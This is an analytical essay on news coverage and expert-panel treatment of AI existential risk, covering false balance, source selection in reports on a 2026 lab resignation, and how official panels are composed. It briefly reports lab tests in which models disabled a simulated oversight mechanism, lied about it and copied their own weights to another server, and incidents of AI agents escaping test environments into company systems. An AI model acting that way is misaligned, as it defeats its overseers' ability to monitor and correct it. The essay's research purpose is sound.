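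Journalism researchers have mostly faulted coverage of AI for being too favourable rather than too alarmist. *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, a review of the evidence by Rasmus Nielsen, then director of the Reuters Institute, concludes that most coverage follows industry's lead and is positive, even uncritical. It draws partly on a review of 30 published studies, which found largely favourable evaluations of AI and a focus on economics. Nielsen also reports that many people in the technology industry complain privately of coverage obsessed with "killer robots", and he cites the independent researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who has documented articles that put extinction ahead of present harms. Most of the research predates the boom in generative AI, and Nielsen notes that early work on British headlines about ChatGPT found them swinging between great promise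 and imminent danger.

Only a few of the 208 American articles from 2021 and 2022 mentioned a threat to humanity's existence, and 90% focused mainly on the present. The most common criticism, made in 53% of articles, was that AI didn't work well enough. Vicsek and colleagues found that the terms "superintelligence" and "artificial general intelligence" almost never appeared, and that articles that used them tended to criticise the ideas as unrealistic.

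The three papers published fewer articles about AI that year than in 2019, however, and the number surged in 2023 after the launch of ChatGPT. Vicsek and colleagues think this later coverage amplified stories of doom. Their figures are a useful baseline but can't be used to describe the press in 2023, let alone 2026.

*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) is the most extensive count. It covers 42,853 English-language articles about AI, published by news outlets in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024, a period that includes ChatGPT's launch. The researchers used OpenAI's GPT-4o to find the articles that reported harms or risks, summarise each harm, and sort the summaries into categories. The table shows the results for the six categories that the model could identify reliably enough.

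| Category of risk | Share of the 16,312 articles that reported any harm |
|---|---|
| Societal (such as lost jobs and political manipulation) | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related (such as privacy and discrimination) | 32.9% |
| Cognitive (such as over-reliance on AI) | 14.2% |
| Content safety (such as sexual or violent material) | 8.3% |
| Existential | 7.2% |
| Environmental | 1.9% |

The 7.2% is a share of only the articles that reported harms. It amounts to about 1,180 articles, or less than 3% of all 42,853. Mentions of existential risk were most common in European and Middle Eastern outlets (9.0%) and least common in African ones. Right-leaning outlets mentioned it more often than left-leaning ones (9.1% versus 6.8%).

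These percentages are approximate. When Allaham and colleagues checked the model against 1,060 harms that two of them had sorted by hand, it had put about 15% in plainly wrong categories. They could also retrieve the text of only about a quarter of the articles they wanted, often because of paywalls, so subscription newspapers are probably under-represented. A later version of the research, *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, compares only six countries and again finds that the emphasis on different risks varies by country. *Framing Generative AI* (Lee and Park, 2026) likewise finds that societal and economic effects were the most common subjects in coverage of generative AI by two of the newspapers that Vicsek and colleagues studied.

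The 27-country figures allow a rough test of the London team's complaint. Existential risk had a 7.2% share in the news, in a category that also included loss of control over AI and AI whose aims conflict with human interests. In the London survey, 3.4% of the worries were coded as existential risk. Adding the survey's separate codes for alignment and control and for disempowerment gives between 4.0% and 8.4% of the answers, depending on how far the codes overlapped. The news share falls inside that range, so by this measure reporters mentioned these risks about as often as researchers did when asked for their greatest worry.

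The match is only approximate, because an article can mention five harms where a researcher names one. Frequency also doesn't measure prominence. A warning of extinction might fill front pages for a week after an open letter and then disappear for months, and a 34-month average would hide that week. The alarm of September 2026 brought another such burst of coverage. Readers may also remember one headline about the end of humanity better than ten about copyright. O'Donovan and colleagues could therefore be right that existential risk is prominent, even though it makes up a small part of the coverage.

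### From a quotation to a perceived consensus

Perceived consensus is what people believe most experts think. It can be badly wrong even if every quotation in the press is accurate, because of how reporters choose whom to quote and how readers generalise from those quotations.

Reporters on deadline need experts who are available the same day. Earlier research summarised by Lüders and colleagues found that journalists also value experts for being well known, reliable and concise, and sometimes choose one who will support the article's argument. Finding a new source takes time, and that person may say nothing usable. A British technology journalist told the Reuters Institute that after finding a source with "a plausible manner", reporters "stick to them for maybe too long". Some reporters also admitted to taking quotations from other outlets' articles or from press releases, so one interview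 can supply many articles.

People who speak clearly are often confident in their views. Suppose a reporter asks two researchers whether AI could cause human extinction. One says that it depends on what the reporter means by AI, that the chance might be 2% or 15%, and that she wouldn't put much weight on either number. The other says the idea is nonsense. Only the second reply fits into the article. A researcher who is certain that humanity is doomed is just as easy to quote, so both extremes get more space than the views in between.

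The reporter has quoted somebody who dismisses the danger, so to be fair she also calls somebody who fears it, and gives each of them a paragraph. She hasn't claimed that the field is evenly divided, but a reader who knows nothing else about AI researchers has seen one on each side and will probably conclude that opinion is split.

In a hypothetical field of 1,000 researchers, 900 think a catastrophe very unlikely and 100 think it likely. If reporters chose two of them at random for each article, 81% of articles would quote two unworried researchers, 18% would quote one of each, and 1% would quote two worried ones. If reporters always quoted one of each, someone who read ten articles would see quotes from ten worried researchers and ten unworried ones, instead of about two and eighteen. Each worried researcher would be nine times as likely to be quoted as each unworried one.

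The twenty quotations may also come from fewer people than the reader thinks. If reporters keep quoting the same two people on each side, the quotations come from four researchers, or 0.4% of the field. Even a careful reader who tried to estimate the balance of opinion from them would have a sample of only four people, whom reporters chose because they are quotable.

Choosing sources for their confidence misleads readers in another way, even when an article balances the two sides. Suppose instead that 20 of the 1,000 researchers are sure of catastrophe, 20 are sure it won't happen, and the other 960 think there is a small chance. An article that quotes one person from each confident group represents those two groups in the right proportion but leaves out 96% of the field. It gives readers the impression that experts are certain and opposed, when most of them are unsure.

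Real opinions look more like this second case, since most respondents to the Expert Survey thought both extremes possible. An article could accurately quote two computer scientists, Roman Yampolskiy at 99% and Yann LeCun at effectively zero. But a reader who averaged the two would get about 50%, ten times the median researcher's answer of 5%.

### False balance

Most of the evidence for this mechanism comes from research on climate change, where it is called false balance. In *Balance as Bias* (2004), Maxwell and Jules Boykoff analysed articles about global warming in four leading American newspapers from 1988 to 2002. About 53% gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans were contributing to the warming and the view that natural variation alone could explain it. Climate scientists were nowhere near evenly divided on that question. The reporters misrepresented the science by following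 the ordinary professional rule of presenting both sides.

An experiment by the psychologist Derek Koehler, published in 2016, tested whether this misleads readers. He told participants exactly how many experts on a panel took each side of various issues. Some participants also read a comment from one expert on each side. These participants saw less agreement among the experts and were worse at distinguishing issues on which experts largely agreed from issues on which they were divided. Newspaper readers rarely learn how many experts take each side, so the effect on them could well be larger.

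The climate comparison doesn't fully apply to AI, because AI researchers have no settled consensus for the press to distort. Critics could call the climate coverage unbalanced because they knew what a fair picture would have been. For AI, whether giving both sides equal space is misleading depends on the question.

The same two quotes can represent researchers' views accurately or inaccurately, depending on the article's subject. For example, the Expert Survey's respondents were split fairly evenly between faster and slower AI progress, so an article on that subject that gave both sides equal space would represent them closely. About 38% gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance, so equal space would exaggerate that group only a little. But if an article is about what researchers worry about most, and half of its sources say extinction, it overstates the share who gave that answer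 in the London survey (3.4%) about fifteenfold.

False balance in climate reporting was also simpler to correct. Reporters could give more weight to the majority because its view rested on measurements that the minority had failed to explain. A majority of AI researchers think extinction unlikely, but nobody can yet check their forecasts, and answers to the Expert Survey changed noticeably with the wording of the questions. If 90% of researchers were sceptical, a reporter who gave sceptics 90% of the space would describe the field accurately, but this would not show that the sceptics were right.

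In climate coverage, an even split between the two sides consistently helped people who doubted the danger, but in AI coverage it could help either side. Popular Science's January 2015 article quoted four researchers who played down the threat, and it would have been better with a worried researcher as well. An article that quotes only people who have resigned in alarm would benefit from a sceptic. Adding the missing view corrects the picture in both cases, provided the reporter also tells readers how common each view is.

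### Does correcting the impression change concern?

Climate researchers have tested whether people's opinions change when they learn what experts think. Sander van der Linden and colleagues (2015), in *The Scientific Consensus on Climate Change as a Gateway Belief*, told Americans that 97% of climate scientists had concluded that human-caused climate change was happening. Participants' estimates of scientific agreement rose by about 13 percentage points, but their belief in climate change and worry about it rose far less. In a later experiment with more than 10,000 people in 27 countries, a consensus message corrected many misperceptions and slightly strengthened belief, but did not directly increase support for public action.

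If AI is similar, giving people a more accurate picture of what researchers think would change their perception of the consensus much more than their fear. Nobody seems to have run the equivalent experiment, which would ask people what share of AI researchers they believe hold a given view, tell some of them the true figure, and then measure their concern. Existing experiments on AI instead vary what people are told about the danger itself.

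*Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three survey experiments with 10,800 participants in total. Participants read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its present harms, or stressed its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about present harms, which remained the greater worry. This is evidence against the common complaint that talk of extinction distracts the public from discrimination and misinformation, though reading a few headlines in a survey is a brief exposure compared with years of news. The experiments also show that coverage can raise concern without any information about how many experts share it.

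At the Harvard book talk in March 2026, a longer exposure had a larger effect. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that the audience's median estimate of the probability of extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%, and the share who called the risk a global priority rose from 93% to 96%. Some of the audience may have changed their minds because of the arguments, and others because two well-informed people on a stage took the subject seriously. The organisers did not ask what people believed most AI researchers thought, so they could not separate the effect of the arguments from that of a changed view of expert opinion.

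People can judge for themselves whether a chatbot makes mistakes, but nobody has experienced human extinction, so they have to rely on what experts say about that risk. Neri and Cozman, as summarised in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024), argue that experts' public statements can therefore amplify awareness of existential risk, and that this awareness may owe more to discussion among experts than to actual incidents. If they are right, people's beliefs about expert opinion should influence their concern about extinction more than their concern about, say, job losses, which an experiment could test.

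Whoever runs the experiment will have to decide which true figure to give participants. The climate experiments could use a single number, 97%, that answered the question most people had in mind. For AI, an experimenter could truthfully say that 58% of researchers in one large survey gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, or that about 3% of researchers in another large survey named existential risk as their main worry. The first figure would probably make many people more worried, and the second would probably reassure them. An experiment that used only one would mostly measure the effect of that choice, so a fair test would need to show some participants the first figure, some the second, and others the full range of researchers' answers.

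## September 2026: a few researchers speak for the field

Late on 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was resigning from Anthropic. He was 27 and had worked for about three years on pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns from vast amounts of text. He had spent most of that time at OpenAI and roughly the last four months at Anthropic. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" in a race to self-improving superintelligence. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) also quoted his claim that executives and senior researchers choose their words to sound sensible in the press but "express fear privately". The post had over 110 million views when Axios published *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, and over 150 million by 10 September, according to Fortune (2026).

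Within hours Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct. He put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10% and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic safety researcher, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are".

On 9 September Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI, joined the board of the company's non-profit foundation. He wrote that recent progress had convinced him of a meaningful risk of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". He put the risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, and said these figures were his own beliefs rather than the output of a model.

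Anthropic's chief executive published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) on Saturday 12 September, according to *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026). He called for slower improvement in AI capabilities so that work on the risks could keep up, though he expected progress to "still seem fast". He listed loss of control among the risks, along with cyberattacks, bioterrorism and economic disruption. Martin reports in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that leaders at OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed with him within 24 hours.

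On 29 September, The Jerusalem Post ran *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*, a story based on video testimonials from current and former lab employees. Palisade Research, an AI safety non-profit, had collected the testimonials and shared them exclusively with Reuters. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of human extinction at 10% or more, which he called "ridiculously high". Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, gave no number but said that the risk was growing quickly and that companies should "just slow down".

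Other insiders had given similar warnings to much smaller audiences. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compares Coxon's post with two earlier ones. Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 drew about a million in two days. Lichtenberg suggests that anger about data centres had made the public more willing to listen. He also describes an "availability cascade", in which a claim seems more plausible each time people hear it, whether or not it is true. The size of Coxon's audience is poor evidence that he was right, since AI did not become a hundred times more dangerous between February and September.

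### From "an Anthropic researcher" to "AI researchers"

Many of the first day's headlines were about one person, identified by his employer. Examples include *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* (Nolan, 2026), *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (The Next Web, 2026) and *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, Associated Press, 2026).

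A day later, The Next Web ran a second article, *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*. That morning, Semafor gave the speakers a grander title in its headline, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026). By 15 September, the introduction to Martin's article referred to "stark new warnings from AI researchers", and two weeks later the headline on the Reuters story also used the phrase "AI researchers".

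The change was somewhat uneven. Chivers used "AI researchers" in a headline at 6:33 on the first morning, four hours before Nolan's headline used the singular. Cove's headline, *Anthropic researchers warn AI could 'kill all humans' within a decade*, used the plural but still named the employer.

All these headlines were accurate, since at least three researchers had spoken by the first morning. But "AI researchers" can mean three people or most of a profession. The Next Web's second article names eight researchers on the worried side, including Coxon. O'Donovan and colleagues found more than 165,000 people who had posted AI papers, so readers who took the headline as a statement about the field were relying on about one in 20,000 of those people.

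News reports also left out some details. The headline of Maxwell (2026), *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'*, changed Hubinger's "greater than 10%" to 10%. The article did report that Hubinger considered the current risks low, but none of the seven reports in the tally below did.

### Whom seven reports quoted

The tally covers seven reports that appeared in the week of Coxon's post: Nolan's, Huamani's, both Next Web reports and three from Axios (the two named above and *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*). It excludes the Reuters story because a safety organisation had gathered the speakers quoted there. Each named person counts once per report if the report quotes or paraphrases their view of the danger or of what to do about it.

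| Report | Lab staff, leaders and board members | Academic AI researchers | Other scientists | Officials and politicians | Campaigners |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nolan | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Huamani | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The Next Web, on the resignation | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The Next Web, on the responses | 6 | 3 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Axios, on the Anthropic insiders | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Axios, on the labs' dilemma | 4 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
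| Axios, on the extinction debate | 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **Total** | **27** | **4** | **0** | **8** | **0** |

Only 20 people made the 39 appearances. Coxon appears in all seven reports and Hubinger in six, together a third of the total. People at the labs made 69% of the appearances, counting Coxon, who had just left, and Christiano, who had just joined a board. The academics were Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist whom The Next Web called an AI researcher.

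The seven reports, from four outlets, quoted no scientist from another field and hardly any AI researcher without a tie to a frontier lab. They are only an illustration, and a reporter covering a resignation from Anthropic will naturally quote people at Anthropic.

### Why the estimates were higher than the survey's

The people quoted gave higher probabilities than the typical respondent to the Expert Survey, although they were not all estimating the same thing.

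| Who | Estimate | Of what | Over what period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger | More than 10% | AI killing all humans | Ten years |
| Nanda | At least 10% | Human extinction | Not given |
| Hinton | 10% "not unreasonable" | Human extinction | Not given |
| Christiano | 15% | Catastrophic loss of control | Three years |
| Amodei (in 2025) | 25% | Things going "really, really badly" | Not given |
| Median conference author (2023) | 5% | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | 100 years |

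Nolan was unusual in citing a survey. She noted that in 2022 the median researcher gave a 10% chance of extinction or a similar disaster from losing control of AI, and called this close to Hubinger's figure. But the survey question set no deadline and covered more than extinction, while Hubinger was talking about everyone dying within ten years. As a crude comparison, spreading each estimate evenly over time gives about 1% a year for Hubinger's 10% and about 0.05% a year for the 2023 median of 5% over a century, a twentyfold difference.

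The press may have picked the most alarmed researchers, or people close to the newest systems may have known things that the survey's respondents did not. Chance is an unlikely explanation if opinion in the field has not changed since 2023. All five people in the table gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance, but only 38% of respondents did in 2023, so five picked at random would all have done so less than 1% of the time. If the share had since doubled to 76%, five random picks would all do so about a quarter of the time. The agreement among the five therefore can't show whether reporters chose unusual people or opinion in the field had moved.

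Other evidence does point to selection. Hubinger, Marks, Christiano and Nanda all specialise in AI safety. The safety leaders polled in February 2026, before the summer's incidents and the newest models, were already this worried, and Amodei gave his 25% estimate in 2025. Hinton left Google in 2023 and has had no inside access to its models since, yet his estimate matches those of people who work at the labs. Axios itself wrote that influential figures had been saying the same for years.

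Reporters did not do all the selecting. Hubinger and Marks volunteered their opinions, and colleagues who thought Coxon was exaggerating had an obvious reason to keep quiet that week. A survey of lab staff could test Coxon's central claim about what people at the labs believe, but nobody seems to have published one that asks for the probability of extinction.

The argument that lab employees know more than the survey's respondents starts with the survey's age. Conference authors answered it in October 2023, nearly three years before Coxon's post. In that time, AI agents had broken out of test environments and into the systems of real companies. According to Nolan, OpenAI started training a model on 28 August that was significantly more powerful than GPT-6 Astra, its best public model. On the day Coxon resigned, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had proved one of the seven Millennium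 Prize problems in mathematics. Axios argued that because lab employees see models before the public does, it would be "reckless not to take them seriously".

Some of the statements fit this account. Amodei wrote that the speed of progress since roughly the summer had helped change his mind about pacing. Two days before Coxon's post, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. If Marks is right that senior staff are more worried, their better access could be the reason. But he gave no figures, and Anthropic's founders set up the company as a more safety-minded rival to OpenAI, so its most senior people may have been worried from the start.

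Much of the new evidence was also public. Christiano pointed to published accounts of the summer's incidents, which were available to professors as well as lab employees. If those accounts changed people's minds, conference authors may have become more worried too, and the quoted researchers would differ less from the rest of the field than the 2023 figures suggest. Sandle's November report of majority support for slowing down is consistent with this, but the survey covered policy, not probabilities.

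Repeating the Expert Survey's questions, with frontier-lab staff as a separate group, would help to show which explanation is right. Higher estimates among all researchers would suggest that public events had changed the field's opinion. Higher estimates only at the labs would point to inside knowledge, and no rise in either group would point to selection. On present evidence, selection best explains why the quoted estimates were so high, since most of these people or their close colleagues had held such views for some time. New knowledge better explains why Christiano and Amodei now thought the danger was so near.

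### Researchers who disagreed

Marcus (2026) published the most direct reply, *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, on 10 September. He accepted Coxon as a credible source on what people at OpenAI and Anthropic think, but not as an authority on whether humanity will survive. He complained that the media rarely make this distinction. Marcus expects superintelligence to exist eventually, but he argues that even a superintelligent machine with a motive to take over would need a way to kill every human, and he has never seen a convincing account of how it could.

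That is a good answer to the argument that people with inside access know better. An employee who has used an unreleased model knows more than Marcus about what it can do, but not necessarily more about war, disease or how societies recover from disasters. The answer doesn't address Christiano's concern about a permanent loss of control in which most, though not necessarily all, people could die.

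The computer scientist Cal Newport argued in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay* that the danger comes from a narrow class of AI agents that companies equip with hacking tools, strip of safeguards and leave running unsupervised for days. He wrote that companies could stop building these agents without losing much. He also doubted that agents based on language models could become superintelligent on their own, and said that many computer scientists without ties to Silicon Valley agreed.

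He gave no count, and the surveys only partly support him. Most of the AAAI panel's respondents shared his doubts about current methods, but in the Expert Survey academics were no more dismissive of the danger than people in industry.

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who had criticised the 2023 pause letter, took a position between alarm and dismissal. The News International's *Can we really prevent an AI extinction event?* (2026) reports that they did not directly address Hubinger's 10% figure. They argued that safety can't rest on alignment alone and also needs human oversight, AI-assisted defence and plans for recovering from attacks. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf agreed that a commercial race was dangerous but objected to letting Amodei, whose company was winning it, decide how fast the industry should go.

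Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, received the most space. Forlini (2026) interviewed him at length for Fortune in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, published on 1 October, more than three weeks after Coxon's post. LeCun blamed the summer's break-ins on "leaky and horribly designed" test environments and said the agents had done what people asked of them. He also attributed much of the alarm to effective altruism and called Amodei "deluded". LeCun now runs his own AI company, so he too has a commercial interest in what the public believes.

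The seven reports from the first week gave dissenters almost no space. Marcus got two sentences in one article. The Next Web wrote that many serious researchers put the risk far lower than Hubinger did, some at effectively zero, but named none of them. Leaving out company chief executives, AI researchers made 26 appearances, and only Marcus's, about 4% of the total, was sceptical. In the 2023 survey, 42% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome less than a 5% chance. Unless opinion had changed enormously since then, the reports greatly under-represented the less worried researchers.

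The most prominent opposition came from government. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, dismissed the warning as a "doom loop", and The Next Web's second headline presented the dispute as one between "AI researchers" and the Pentagon. Popular Science had contrasted worried outsiders with calm AI researchers in January 2015, but readers in September 2026 saw AI researchers as the worried side and an official as the calm one. AI researchers disagreed among themselves in both years.

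## Official scientific panels and who counts as an authority

Reporters had to find experts within hours of Jacob Coxon's resignation, but governments can take longer. Since 2023 they have appointed panels of scientists to review the evidence on AI. Two of these panels work for many countries. The first produces the *International AI Safety Report*, which grew out of a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote its second edition. The second is the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which published its first findings in July 2026. Yoshua Bengio chairs the first and co-chairs the second with Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize.

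### How the two bodies chose their experts

Governments nominate only some of the contributors to the International AI Safety Report. Their nominees, from more than 30 countries and international organisations, sit on an advisory panel that comments on drafts. The writers decide what to include, and Bengio has ultimate responsibility. The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) lists the original panel, to which Australia nominated the chief scientist of its national research agency, Canada its chief science advisor, and Brazil a professor of computing. A nominee may therefore be someone a government trusts on science in general rather than a specialist in AI.

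Bengio and colleagues list 33 writers with their employers but not their disciplines. Eighteen work at universities or public research institutes, 12 at think tanks and specialist research organisations, and one at a British government research agency. The other two are independent. None works for a frontier lab, though Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI reviewed drafts.

Another 24 people serve as senior advisers. Judging by their careers, about 17 are computer scientists or engineers. The others include the economist Daron Acemoglu, the sociologist Alondra Nelson, and specialists in law and politics. The advisers disagree widely about the risk of extinction. Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell have warned of it, while Thomas Dietterich refused to take the Expert Survey because it asked about extinction. Another adviser, Arvind Narayanan, considers estimates of the risk too unreliable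 for policy. His co-author Sayash Kapoor is one of the 33 writers.

The UN recruited panel members through an open call, and more than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied for the 40 places, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. The Secretary-General recommended candidates for their expertise in AI and related fields, and sought a balance of disciplines, regions and genders, with at most two members of any nationality. The General Assembly appointed them on 12 February 2026. According to UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*, the United States asked for a recorded vote, and the panel faced an objection that its mandate went too far.

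The short biographies in the United Nations' *Panel Members* allow a rough count by discipline.

| Main field | Members |
|---|---|
| Computing and AI | 31 |
| Physics | 2 |
| Economics | 1 |
| Philosophy | 1 |
| Medicine | 1 |
| Journalism | 1 |
| Children's rights online | 1 |
| AI governance | 1 |
| Unclear from the biography | 1 |

Some of these classifications are debatable. The economist, Leslie Teo, now leads the development of a language model in Singapore, so he could also count as an AI specialist.

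Computing specialists hold 78% of the seats, but few of them specialise in the dangers of advanced AI. Most work on other subjects, such as human-computer interaction, optimisation, data visualisation and language technology. Only two of the 40 biographies, those of Qinghua Lu and Maximilian Nickel, mention AI safety or alignment directly. Bengio also counts as a safety specialist because he runs LawZero, a non-profit that tries to design safe AI. No biography describes a member as a forecaster or a national security specialist.

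The UN does not say how many applicants came from each discipline, so the large share of members from computing could reflect who applied or whom the Secretary-General preferred. Either way, the panel's composition shows whom the UN regards as authorities on AI, not that they worry about superintelligence more than anyone else.

### What the panels write about loss of control

Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it would be extremely costly or impossible. They don't estimate its probability, but they write that expert opinion on it "varies greatly". They report that some experts consider such scenarios implausible, while others think they are likely enough to deserve attention, given that they could end in human extinction.

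They trace the disagreement to three uncertainties: whether AI will become capable enough to undermine human control, whether it will tend to do so, and whether people will deploy it where it can. Sceptics argue that AI will never be capable enough or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Laboratory tests provide some evidence on the first two questions. When researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs", some disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about it. In at least one study, a model copied what it had been told were its own code and weights to a new server.

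Bengio and colleagues concluded that AI systems could not yet cause a loss of control, partly because they still failed at long tasks. Their evidence stops in December 2025, seven months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) is blunter. The panel warns that AI's abilities are outpacing methods for managing the risks, which "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". Its members write that nobody has a reliable way to keep control of highly autonomous systems, and that the risk of losing control of AI agents grows significantly as people give them more freedom to act. They give no probability either, and mention superintelligence in passing as one of the things the term "AI" has come to cover.

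The panel's mandate is to document scientific disagreement as well as consensus. It describes economic forecasts that differ by a factor of ten and explains why they differ, but it gives no comparable account of disagreement about loss of control. It also lists seven examples of areas where it can't yet draw confident conclusions, and loss of control is not among them.

The 40 members' endorsement of the report does not show that they agree about the danger. They endorsed it only as a "broad consensus", which did not require anyone to accept every point, and they had just four months between their first meeting and publication. A sceptic about superintelligence could accept the passages on control because those passages are mostly about AI agents that already exist.

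Bengio signed the 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence, so critics might suspect that he steered both texts. However, the UN document is blunter than the International AI Safety Report, even though he has the final say on the report and is one of 40 members of the UN panel. This is only weak evidence that he didn't steer them, because the UN panel wrote later, when AI agents were more capable, which could also explain the blunter wording.

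Bengio, the Brazilian AI researcher Teresa Ludermir and the German machine-learning researcher Bernhard Schölkopf contributed to both the UN panel and the International AI Safety Report. The panel also cites the report repeatedly, including on alignment and on the dilemma of acting before the evidence is complete. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two independent reviews would be.

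A group with different members put less emphasis on catastrophe. Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) led *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, a review for the World Internet Conference whose contributors came mostly from Chinese companies and institutes. They thought the most pressing risks were crime and misuse, false information, and failures of critical systems, and wrote that the conditions that could trigger catastrophic and existential risks "remain insufficiently understood".

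Even this group overlaps with the others, so a few people help shape several official accounts of what experts believe. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, of the University of Cambridge, informally reviewed the International AI Safety Report and chairs the European Union's scientific panel on AI. According to the European Commission, that panel held a special meeting in October 2026 about incidents in which people had lost control of models.

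### Which field owns the question

Whether governments have picked the right people depends on what a person must know to judge superintelligence. *Rethinking Expertise* (2007), by the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans, distinguishes contributory expertise, the ability to do a field's work, from interactional expertise, the ability to discuss that work competently with the people who do it.

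Collins tested the distinction on himself after spending years among physicists trying to detect gravitational waves. He and one of the physicists answered the same technical questions, and nine researchers in the field tried to tell which answers came from the physicist. Seven couldn't decide, and two chose Collins. He had learned how the physicists reason, although he could not have built a detector himself. Collins and Evans argue that learning to reason this way takes long conversation with specialists and that reading their papers isn't enough.

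By this standard, someone can have an informed opinion about AI without ever having trained a model. Experience training models is also not enough to make a person competent to discuss AI safety. Most of the people Field surveyed had either never heard of scalable oversight or had only heard of it.

Nobody has contributory expertise in superintelligence, because nobody has built one or tried to control one, but people do have expertise in parts of the problem. The first three rows below are based on the uncertainties that Bengio and colleagues describe, and the last is based on Gary Marcus's objection that even a hostile superintelligence would need a way to kill everyone.

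| What would have to happen | Who knows most about it |
|---|---|
| AI becomes able to escape human control | Machine-learning researchers, forecasters |
| It tends to use that ability | Alignment researchers, philosophers who study goals and rational choice |
| People give it the access it needs | Economists, political scientists, computer security specialists |
| People fail to stop it or to survive it | Military planners, biologists, specialists in disasters |

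The probability of extinction by this route is the product of four probabilities, each assuming that the earlier steps have happened. Suppose a machine-learning researcher can estimate the first two to within a factor of two, but can only guess the other two to within a factor of ten. Her final answer could then be off by a factor of up to 400 (2 × 2 × 10 × 10). Her technical knowledge improves the estimate, but most of the uncertainty comes from subjects she has never studied.

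In *Epistemic Trespassing* (2019), the philosopher Nathan Ballantyne describes people who are competent in one field but pass judgment in another where they lack competence. For example, the chemist Linus Pauling won two Nobel Prizes and then promoted large doses of vitamin C as a cancer treatment, which clinical trials did not support. Ballantyne points out that trespassing is hard to avoid because many questions need evidence and skills from several fields.

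Superintelligence is such a hybrid, so anyone who states a p(doom) is trespassing on some field outside their own. A physicist who says 20% and a machine-learning professor who says 0.1% could both be accused of this, though newspapers are more likely to call the professor an expert. Ballantyne recommends modesty and collaboration across fields. The official panels attempt such collaboration, but the UN panel has one economist and one philosopher alongside 31 computing specialists, so it is best equipped for the first row of the table and worst equipped for the last.

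### Hinton, LeCun and Bostrom

Geoffrey Hinton indisputably has contributory expertise in neural networks, and one of his reasons for concern draws directly on it. Identical copies of a digital network can learn different things and then pool what they learn by sharing their weights, which human brains cannot do. His argument that AI could therefore overtake people is within his own field, but his view that a 10% chance of extinction is not unreasonable also depends on judgments about politics, security and human resilience.

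Hinton's 2016 prediction about radiologists shows why the difference matters. He said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. He was largely right that AI would become good at reading scans, but radiologists do more than read scans, and their jobs also depend on law and hospital budgets. Ten years later, the United Nations panel described radiologists using AI to find breast cancer earlier.

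Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, has similar technical credentials but doesn't fear that AI will cause human extinction. His view that language models alone won't reach human-level intelligence falls within his field. He also argues that intelligence doesn't bring a desire to dominate, and that engineers will build safe AI as they learned to build safe jet engines. Those claims depend partly on how motives arise and whether companies will take enough care, so LeCun goes outside his expertise about as much as Hinton does.

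The three prizewinners all know neural networks well but still disagree, which suggests that their differences come mainly from other parts of the problem or from different attitudes to weak evidence. Hinton and LeCun both invented much of the technology, so that credential doesn't give an editor a reason to quote only one of them.

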